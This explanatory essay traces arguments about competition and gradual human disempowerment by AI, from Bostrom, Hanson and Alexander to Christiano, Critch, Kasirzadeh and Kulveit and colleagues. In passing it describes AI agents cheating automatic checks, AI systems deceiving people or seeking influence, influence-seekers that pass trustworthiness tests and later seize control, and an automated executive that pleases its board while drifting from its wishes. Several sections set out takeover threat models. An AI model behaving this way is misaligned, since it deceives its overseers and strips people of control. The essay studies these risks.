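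The first version of that paper dates from 2001. In a message quoted on the SL4 mailing list in October 2004, Bostrom mentioned that he also had a longer essay on the subject, half-written since that year. The economist Robin Hanson was earlier. In March 1998 he announced on the Extropians list a paper about competition between space settlers (Hanson 1998), five years before the paperclip example appeared there.

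### Hobbyists and their rivals

Bostrom's argument starts with the speed of reproduction. Human evolution is slow because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. An AI system, or an upload (a human mind transferred to a computer), could copy itself almost at once if it had the hardware. Suppose many such agents compete. Some spend part of their income on what Bostrom calls hobbies, meaning anything but the most productive use of the money. Others reinvest everything in growth, so their share of the total keeps rising.

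Bostrom argues that play presumably evolved because it was useful, so the fact that evolution produced creatures that enjoy it does not show that competition will leave room for hobbies. The activities that are profitable in a future economy may not be ones we would value, and may not be carried out by anything conscious.

Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition could crowd out human goods among uploads, which are human minds run on computers. In one, uploads that take time for leisure produce less, so only those that do nothing but work multiply. In the other, uploads replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the job more efficiently, until nobody conscious is left. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a society with great wealth and brilliant technology but no one there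 to benefit.

Bostrom described the 2002 version as a suggestive narrative, not a proof, and distinguished two ways an agent can be "outcompeted". Its share of all resources can shrink while its own holdings grow, or its holdings can dwindle to nothing. Hobbyists would lose only their share if property rights were nearly perfect, but he feared that without such rights more efficient competitors would drive them to extinction. Writers on gradual disempowerment now make much the same distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but live well, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure even basic needs.

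### How long would it take?

Suppose everybody's resources yield 5 per cent a year. One group holds 99 per cent of the total, spends two-fifths of its yield on things it enjoys, and so grows by 3 per cent. A second group holds the other 1 per cent, reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent. The first group starts out 99 times as rich as the second, and each year that ratio falls by a factor of 1.05/1.03. The two are level after *t* years, where

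*t* = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 239.

By then the hobbyists are more than a thousand times as rich as when they started. They have lost half of a much larger economy, but this took about 250 years, so they have had plenty of time to notice and change the rules.

If the second group grows by 30 per cent a year, the same formula gives about 20 years. By then the hobbyists are only 80 per cent richer than at the start, and after another 20 years they hold 1 per cent of the total, so the whole reversal fits into one working life. Cutting the second group's starting share from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only doubles the wait.

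A gap that large can't come from thrift. If ordinary resources yield 5 per cent, a group growing by 30 per cent must have a better means of production, such as machines that build more machines. But the hobbyists could buy those machines too. If they earned 30 per cent and still spent two percentage points on enjoyment, their rivals would need 296 years to catch up. In this example, spending on enjoyment does the hobbyists little harm, but refusing the machines ruins them. The danger is therefore most urgent when people must turn down the faster method to keep something they value, such as having a human make a decision that a machine makes better and sooner.

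### Stars that belong to whoever arrives first

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson modelled competition at an interstellar frontier without property rights. Each settlement grows for a while, then launches "seeds" towards further stars, and many seeds are destroyed on the way. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so whoever lands first keeps it. Settlers have different preferences, and each settlement is free to act on its own.

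Hanson asked who would be at the frontier after a very long time. Suppose each frontier settlement produced, on average, two surviving successors. Some of its descendants could then launch sooner or fly faster, accept heavier losses, and still keep up their numbers, so they would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until no surplus is left to trade for speed. Each frontier settlement then has, on average, exactly one surviving successor, however rich the stars the frontier passes through. In Hanson's notation, the frontier moves at the highest value of *x*/*T* (the distance between one generation and the next, divided by the time between them) for which the expected number of successors is at least one.

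So all the growth goes into speed. Settlers at the frontier come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. If those who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He was trying to explain why our region of space looks quiet and unused, and suggested that a region might look this way after such a wave had passed through it.

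Selection of this kind takes many generations. *Space races* points out that settlers who made very long journeys would go through few generations, so competition might push them towards different strategies. According to Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies similar reasoning to an economy on Earth. Companies can copy emulated human minds, or "ems", so cheaply that wages fall to roughly the cost of running one. Ems work most of the time, but they still have friends, lovers and pride in their jobs, and Hanson thinks many of their lives would be worth living. He and Bostrom agree about the competitive pressure but differ over how much of human nature a productive worker would need to keep. Nobody has evidence on that question, because such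 minds don't exist yet.

### Moloch and the fish farms

The blogger Scott Alexander gave this kind of competition its popular name in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a false god in the Bible, and Alexander took him from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as Language Log explains in *"Moloch's bargain"?*. Alexander thought capitalism, which many readers took Moloch to stand for, was a big part of the meaning but didn't quite fit. His examples include arms races and animals that breed until they starve.

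One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out the profit. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, every farm makes $700. An owner who then switches his filter off makes $999, while the others drop to $699. Switching off leaves an owner $299 better off whatever the others do, so they all switch off and earn nothing, although none of them wanted a dirty lake.

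*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that niceness can triumph if they are only 95 per cent selfish. In the fish farm example, suppose this means that each owner counts a dollar lost by someone else as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other owners $999 between them, which he counts as a loss of about $50, so he still switches it off. That much kindness would save the lake only if filters cost less than about $50. Kindness may achieve more in real life, where neighbours also shame and shun each other, but how much is enough depends on how much people lose by behaving well.

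### The company without people

Two years later, in *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) applied the idea to a single firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother drives her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the people around it have other purposes.

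Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow quickly and go on building mines, roads and factories without benefiting anyone.

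Alexander saw a serious problem with his own story. The first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so all demand should lead back to a human being. He thought of two ways this link could break. First, firms might accidentally form a closed loop. A steel company that wants only mining robots and a robot company that wants only steel could trade with each other forever and have no reason to stop growing. Second, a hundred firms might stand between a mine and the nearest customer, each serving the next slightly imperfectly. If every firm were 99 per cent faithful and the errors multiplied, the mine would be 37 per cent faithful to what the customer wanted.

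The errors need not multiply like that, because a carmaker stops paying for steel that doesn't make good cars. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) replies to the loop argument that Alexander assumes the iron mines belong to the loop or to nobody. If people own the ore, the robots can't multiply without their consent. That is a good answer as long as courts enforce the ownership, so the argument again depends on Bostrom's condition about property. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

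Other writers argue that companies already resemble the paperclip machine. In a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed the fear that an AI told to pick strawberries might destroy civilisation to pick more of them. He thought the technologists who worry about this were describing their own industry, in which firms chase market share just as single-mindedly. Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* (2021) argues that the dangerous superintelligence may already exist, in the form of corporate capitalism.

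Comparing a company to the paperclip machine is useful but exaggerated. A company can pollute a river because the river isn't in its accounts, just as the town's software built over the parks. But a company also depends on customers and courts, and its employees can refuse, resign, leak documents or not work very hard. These restraints make a company run by people unlike the paperclip machine, though it would become more like one with each person it replaced. Alexander's battery firm loses the restraints one at a time.

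### Would natural selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will shape AI systems. It requires variation, some inheritance of traits, and traits that affect how widely their bearers spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many models, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that nobody uses. Firms and armies under competitive pressure will favour systems that need less supervision, and a system that deceives people or gains influence when that helps it may spread further than one that doesn't. Animals often help relatives, or others that can help them in return, but Hendrycks doubts that similar behaviour would protect people, who are not related to AI systems and might soon have little to offer them.

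Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles domestication rather than natural selection. Wolves became dogs because people chose to breed the tame ones. AI developers can likewise use foresight to select for obedience and harmlessness, and even in a ruthless market, customers may well want those traits. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

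Boudry and Friederich have the better account of AI development so far. No model spreads unless somebody trains it, sells it or runs it, and the wide gap between the least and most dishonest agents in Gray Swan's tests suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. But selecting for one trait can bring others with it. People bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, developers who reward agents for passing automatic checks have produced some that cheat. Developers who must outsell their rivals also aren't free to put tameness above everything else. The domestication analogy addresses the risk from selfish machines better than the risk from obedient ones that help their owners push everyone else to compete harder.

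### Conditions and ways out

All these versions of the argument depend on much the same conditions. Competitors must differ in how much they will sacrifice. Their successors must inherit that difference. This is easy for software that copies itself exactly but far from certain among people, whose heirs may spend what their grandparents saved. Something everyone needs must be scarce enough that one competitor's growth leaves less for others. And there must be no one able to make and enforce a rule against the sacrifice.

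Real competition often fails to meet these conditions, which is why human goods such as weekends survive. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander listed four restraints on competition: surplus resources, physical limits such as the need for sleep, the need to please human customers and workers, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three but thought it could either strengthen or weaken coordination, so he put most of his hope there.

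An ordinary law requiring filters would solve the fish farmers' problem, and every owner would vote for it, because each earns $700 with it and nothing without it. Protecting hobbyists is harder, because their rivals benefit from the competition and have no reason to agree to limits. Bostrom suggested taxing those who spend nothing on hobbies. In the earlier example, a yearly tax of 1.9 per cent on the holdings of the group growing by 5 per cent would slow its growth to the hobbyists' 3 per cent. For a group growing by 30 per cent, the tax would have to be about 21 per cent, and the group would have a strong reason to move somewhere without one.

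For this reason Bostrom thought the only lasting remedy might be a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to prevent competition at the highest level. His examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, either of which could leave room for a great variety of independent groups. Alexander reached a similar conclusion, hoping for a benevolent superintelligence that would tend the world like a gardener. Both proposals would remove the danger from competition, but they would also create a body that nobody could resist if it went wrong.

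How much of this is necessary depends on how much good values disadvantage the people who hold them. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates work from the values that direct it. Parents who love their children don't need to be good at fighting to protect them, because they can hire a security guard. Carlsmith is confident that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, but human values could still compete if highly capable AI systems served them, much as the hobbyists kept pace once they had bought the machines.

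He then distinguishes two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. In an arms race, or on the polluted lake, all sides would prefer a different outcome, so they have a reason to coordinate, and better technology may help them do it. The problem is harder when good values are themselves a handicap. They usually need not be, because someone who wants happy people and a paperclip-maximising machine can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they do with them at the end. Christiano called the general form of this claim the strategy-stealing assumption.

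Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy gets an agent to the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. The paperclip machine wouldn't do it, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and it would sign a treaty against such waste. The locust would burn the galaxy and has no interest in a treaty, because consuming galaxies to spread faster is already what it wants. Good agents may also face smaller handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, having frail human bodies to protect, and spending effort on making sure that their successors share their values.

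Whether locusts would win depends partly on unknown facts about space travel and warfare. Carlsmith also doubts that their world would be entirely worthless, since locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that sophisticated might be conscious. But he thinks people shouldn't simply let unlimited competition run, because it could plausibly end very badly. He favours preventing locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful, but he finds the means alarming. They might include limits on reproduction, technology or settlement, and seeking perfect control from above may lead to stagnation or totalitarian rule.

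## How did AI researchers come to expect loss of control without a takeover?

Scott Alexander had expected superintelligence to arrive before any economy that ran without people. Between 2019 and 2024, several AI researchers came to take the opposite order seriously. They thought companies and governments might use AI almost everywhere before any single system could overpower humanity, and that people might lose control in the process.

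### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thought that failure would probably come after AI had spread through the economy. He rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He expected something closer to that image only if progress were very fast, in which case the same problems would occur inside one laboratory.

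The first part of his post is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of message and send more of the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because it depends on whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants, and no quick test will show that. Machine learning can search vast numbers of strategies for the first task, but trial and error is much less useful for the second. Christiano saw the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

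Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer. At first the best way to do this may be to police well, but later it may be to hide failures, discourage complaints and manipulate the public. Policing would then improve before getting worse, the same pattern as in the town whose software built over the parks. The best remedy there was for the council to keep correcting the objective.

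Christiano explained how that remedy could stop working. For a while, people notice the problems and patch the measures. As the systems grow more complex, the patching becomes too difficult for human reasoning, so people hand that to AI too and judge its work by another measure. Eventually, any large attempt at reform is opposed by millions of systems pursuing simple goals. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", using the same word Bostrom had used for the slow catastrophe he described.

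### Systems that fail together

The second part is about patterns that tend to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples include living organisms, corrupt bureaucracies and companies obsessed with growth. AI training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. If it produces a system that seeks influence and understands its situation, that system will score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Tests of trustworthiness may not help, since passing them is also a way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

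These influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as it benefited them. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems might fail and cause others to fail. If society depended too heavily on automation to recover, the influence-seekers would have more to gain by grabbing what they could than by cooperating. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he thought it could also happen quietly, with generals giving an order and finding that the automated army ignored it.

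One reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. We couldn't easily recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied that many coups can happen at once without much coordination, as in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. The example shows that a joint failure is possible, but not that AI systems would expect to gain from one.

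In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano corrected readers who thought he had ruled out a takeover, explaining that robot armies were an important aspect of the second part. Even in the first part, he expected AI to take over by force perhaps about a year after people lost their influence. He wrote about the period before the takeover because people could still do something then. Both parts describe what he expected if developers failed to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, though his median forecast was that they would succeed.

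In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared handing work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. Once this workforce is much more powerful than humans, people have no other way to get the work done, and the workforce can stop them from reversing the change.

### Many systems and no culprit

Christiano still mainly hoped to make each AI system try to do what people want. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that researchers also need to study what happens when many people use many systems. Any technique that lets one person delegate a task to one AI will soon spread, and the resulting systems will affect each other in ways their makers may not foresee.

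Critch and Krueger introduced the term "prepotent" for AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way people could not stop even if they all agreed to try. Prepotent AI need not be superintelligent. A virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than it, by copying itself faster than the animal's immune system can respond. Prepotent AI also need not be a single agent, because Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, whether its members cooperate, compete or do neither. AI can also become prepotent after people have started using it, so there may never be a decision about whether to launch a prepotent AI.

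Critch and Krueger thought such a change would probably be deadly by default, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. They compared a prepotent AI chosen arbitrarily to a planet chosen arbitrarily, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers don't choose designs arbitrarily, and Critch and Krueger left open how much care would be enough to keep the Earth fit for people.

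### The production web

A year later, Critch, a former stock trader and MIRI researcher, turned this idea into a story. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, began with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out each step. Competition between firms is another example, and in his story it leads to what he called the production web:

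1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly.
2. Firms that automate more work faster and negotiate better deals. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, until nearly all have either automated or closed.
3. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and power trade more and more with each other, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can supply everything they need.
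4. For a while people live well. Goods are cheap, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and it is hard to bring a legal case against companies that give consumers so much for so little.
5. The firms no longer need people as workers or customers. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't. By then the firms are too well defended, and too important to everyday life, for anyone to shut them down.

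Critch told the story in several versions to show how little the details matter. Either engineers or managers may lose their jobs first. Banks may automate, or the firms may stop using them. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but the firms move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries either relax theirs or decline. In the fastest version, most of the change takes little more than a year. In every version, shutting down one company would achieve little because another would take its place. Critch therefore wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer.

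Critch's story improves on Alexander's by giving companies a reason to form a closed loop. Every fast firm does better by dealing with other fast firms, whereas Alexander's steel and robot companies formed their loop by accident.

The post still assumes that businesses nearly always adopt the most efficient method. One reviewer, who admired it, pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Another thought the biggest dangers come from AI agents with bad goals, and that the post drew attention away from them.

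### Does it take badly aligned AI?

The last step of the story is the hardest to explain, because firms that may no longer need customers still have owners, who need to eat and breathe. In the comments below the post, Christiano asked why the owners' interests would disappear. Critch had written that the firms' real objectives were opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the early days of the boom. To Christiano, this sounded like ordinary misalignment.

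An automated chief executive that really served its shareholders would automate as quickly as one that didn't, make the same deals and earn just as much, but it would use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If farmland and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories, and if it saw a disaster coming, it would tell the board. So although competition explains why such firms would produce a great deal, it doesn't explain why their owners would die.

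Critch replied by describing how a board might give up control. At first the automated executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to manage without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies are doing the same. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but they can't agree to do it. Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. If a process keeps 99.99 per cent of what people want at each step, almost nothing is left after a million steps. But as in Alexander's long chain of suppliers, the errors build up like this only if nobody corrects them.

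Christiano still called this executive misaligned, because it kept the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wanted. He also thought that firms could afford to look after people, much as Bostrom's hobbyists could afford their hobbies once they had bought the machines. If most of the economy reinvested 99 per cent of its income and one group only 95 per cent, he estimated, that group's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (Compound growth gives a smaller fall, of about a third.)

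Another participant, Carl Shulman, added that a few governments control much of the world's wealth and military power, and have regulated companies for far less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but he thought the production web would require a severe failure of alignment.

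This dispute is partly about words. An executive that obeys an order to stop consulting the board is following the board's instructions, though perhaps not doing what the board wants. The dispute is also about how much work consultation takes, which is a factual question. If a small team can check a system in a couple of days, the checks are practical for boards and governments can require them. If checking takes a large share of the effort that went into building the system, firms that skip it will gain a big advantage.

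Christiano has the better argument about the story as Critch first told it. Still, the exchange about the board shows how people could give up oversight of obedient AI one step at a time. This could lead to extinction only if boards and governments also failed to act on warnings from their own systems.

Critch and Christiano disagreed more about what to do than about what the future might look like. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a failure story that he described as similar to Critch's in many ways. But Christiano thought extra researchers would do the most good by working on intent alignment, while Critch thought they should study how companies and countries with powerful AI could make agreements and keep them.

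### Harm with nobody accountable

Stuart Russell had used one person and one machine as a model for humanity's relationship with all its machines. In *TASRA* (2023), he and Critch wrote that this "monolithic view" was not enough. They sorted the ways AI could harm a whole society by who would be responsible, starting with whether any unified group, such as a company or an army, was mainly accountable for the AI. If so, the harm might be larger or worse than the technology's creators expected, a side effect they chose to ignore, or something that criminals or states intended. If not, the harm fell under "diffusion of responsibility", and the production web was one example.

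AI researchers also had a real example in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. This is good evidence that automated systems can do great harm together without anyone planning it, but weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control, because people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

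To explain why people might not manage that next time, Critch and Russell pointed to ants that feed on acacia trees. Over time the ants lose the ability to digest anything else, and have to protect the trees to survive. People who relied on automated industry for food and power would likewise find it hard to switch off, even if it began to harm them. In Critch and Russell's best ending for the production web, people do shut it down, but then face decades of hardship and possibly famine.

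This version also gives more detail on the source of the firms' objectives. The software learns to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human business leaders. That makes the bad objective more plausible, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because software that served its owners would still try to keep them alive.

### A slow build-up and a sudden collapse

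The expected ending changed again in January 2024, when Kasirzadeh distinguished accumulative risk from the decisive risk posed by a single superintelligence that grows stronger with each success. An accumulative catastrophe results from disruptions that have many sources and make each other worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People don't trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in other AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments busy with crises at home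 can't organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The last stage resembles Christiano's "bang", since both involve a shock that spreads through systems that people have come to depend on. But Kasirzadeh's scenario does not require any AI system to be waiting for a chance to seize power. Much of the malice comes from people, who launch the cyberattack and spread disinformation, so the scenario is a better example of catastrophe without a rogue AI than of catastrophe without ill will.

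An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent. She accepts that her model needs further testing, and suggests using computer simulations to look for thresholds and early warning signs.

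### One researcher's 50 per cent

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (October 2024) put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 85 per cent. He attributed 35 percentage points to people losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability, and the other 50 to "industrial dehumanization", in which people survive that stage but gradually cede the Earth to an automated economy. He thought this second process would most likely become irreversible in the 2030s, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

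These figures are one researcher's judgement, and he did not derive them from a model or data. They are much higher than those he gave in 2021, when he put the chance of extinction through a competitive race at 10 per cent or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most.

By 2024 he also had a different answer to Christiano's question about the owners. Machines could replace humanity even if the AI obeyed its owners throughout, because some owners would not mind, an attitude Critch calls "successionism". Those who hold it include people who think humanity deserves to die out, people who see AI as our children, and people who care more about their own short-term goals. He expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate the process, and to grow more powerful as it went on. His evidence is mostly personal. After talking to hundreds of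 colleagues, he believed that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, were comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals.

This explains how obedient AI could take part in humanity's destruction, but it makes the politics harder to believe. As one reader pointed out, most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The reader thought the main difficulty would be getting them to agree on whether it was happening and what to do about it. Another asked why the process would be slow, since AI advanced enough to run the whole economy would also give somebody the means to kill everyone quickly. Critch's 50 per cent therefore depends on the majority failing to act for years, and on no faster catastrophe happening first.

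He hoped to improve the odds by strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that they would have the money and political influence to defend human interests. He had co-founded a company that uses AI to help patients research their health problems, and he wrote the post partly to explain why. Early in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues published an argument that does not depend on a minority accepting human extinction.

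## What does the gradual disempowerment argument claim, and does its central premise hold?

Christiano and Critch had described how people might lose control of automated firms. Early in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that firms, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do because they can't run without us. A government that ruins its people loses its taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. If AI removes that need, these institutions may stop serving people well, even if every AI system follows its instructions and nobody wants people to suffer. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the argument in *Position* at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

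They make six claims:

1. Large institutions such as markets and governments respond to what people do, and for now they mostly produce outcomes that people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep it so: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the institutions' dependence on human work and thought.
3. If institutions come to need people less, both of these weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
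4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Institutions affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "implicit alignment" for cases where institutions serve people because they depend on them. This differs from deliberate control, such as when voters elect a party that promises to cut taxes. A tax office also needs clerks to send out the bills and a public that mostly pays voluntarily, so any government would struggle to collect a tax that nearly everyone thought outrageous.

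Deliberate control also depends on people's work. Shoppers can punish a firm by buying elsewhere only if they have money to spend, and most of them get it from wages. A strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because" people were necessary. Most of the argument depends on this strong premise. If votes, laws, habits or ordinary decency would keep institutions serving people they didn't need, replacing human work would be much less dangerous.

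### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues collected in December 2024. The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Most of the money therefore circulates between firms and workers. Firms pay people to work, people spend their wages, and firms make what those people will buy. If AI does the work, people receive less of the money, and their wishes have less effect on what the economy produces.

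Earlier machines also replaced workers, but people could move on to harder tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still had to know which calculation to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the harder tasks as well.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes four pressures that would push firms to replace people with AI without anyone planning it. The first is competition, as in Critch's production web, where firms that keep people in charge fall behind. The second is that AI is easier to expand, since an accountant takes years to train, while a company can run another copy of a program for the price of the computing. Regulation adds a third, because employers owe their staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social-security contributions, none of which they owe an AI system. Finally, people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over,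 sometimes before AI can do the work, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the switch to AI more likely.

People might get no warning from their wages that machines are replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last task is automated. For example, if machines do nine-tenths of the work on a house, far more output than before depends on the electrician who does the rest, so builders will pay well for the job. When machines can do nearly everything, all the workers compete for the few remaining tasks and drive each other's pay down.

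So rising pay wouldn't prove that workers were safe. But the graph assumes that machines eventually take every task, so it isn't evidence that a collapse is coming. If people kept enough jobs, perhaps because customers wanted humans to do them, wages could hold up.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. Drawing on evolutionary theory, they treat these as competing to spread and survive. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and money do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses.

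Until now, even harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Suppose a movement convinces farmers to burn their seed corn. By the next year its followers are hungry, and the villages that kept their seed are growing at their expense. Few believers remain to pass the idea on, and anyone who watched has a good reason to ignore it. This protection was limited, since an ideology can kill a great many people and still keep enough followers to continue.

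AI could remove even that protection. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, an idea could last without doing anything for people or having any human believers. Culture might also change faster, leaving people less time to become wary of each new kind of manipulation, as they slowly have with spam and propaganda bots. They would still have reasons to welcome AI, because it can offer patience and affection that many people don't get enough of from others.

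The closest thing to a real example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, will now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues call the harm small. The example is also weakened because it was people who spread the conversations, because they found them fascinating.

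### The state

Most governments depend on taxes from their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and productive. If governments depended on taxes from AI profits instead, that reason would weaken.

Governments also need soldiers and police. If a ruler treats the population too badly, soldiers' families suffer too, and the army may overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire. A government could use autonomous weapons in place of soldiers who might rebel or refuse, and AI surveillance might let the police stop a protest before people gather.

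People write, interpret and enforce the law, using their judgement at each stage. If AI systems drafted the laws and decided the cases, there would be less room for that judgement, and the law might become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI's help.

Rulers have good reasons to want these changes. An AI administrator works round the clock and, if it stays under control, doesn't take bribes or build a personal following. Countries that kept people in these jobs might also fall behind rivals that replaced them. Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still officially decide, while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted the text and explained existing law.

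Life under such a government might be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists can now make more elaborate traditional work and distribute it more widely, although their cultures have little influence in the countries they live in. (The comparison leaves out that they lost their influence through conquest, not in small, sensible steps.) For absolute disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. The economy would produce more than ever, and entertainment might cost almost nothing, but many people couldn't afford the necessities of life.

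### Repairs that move the problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, culture and the state have on each other can work against people as easily as for them. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but for decades the tobacco industry used its money to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes. Companies that no longer needed human workers could likewise spend their profits on weakening the rules that protected people, and each success would bring in more profit to spend.

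A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Their main example is redistribution. Suppose a country has ten million workers, each of whom pays $20,000 a year in tax. If a tenth of them emigrate, the government loses $20 billion a year, so it has a strong reason to keep them content. Now suppose AI takes over the work, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays each of the ten million people $30,000 a year. If a tenth of them emigrate, the government saves $30 billion a year. People may be no poorer than before, but they now rely on the government for their income, and it no longer relies on their taxes.

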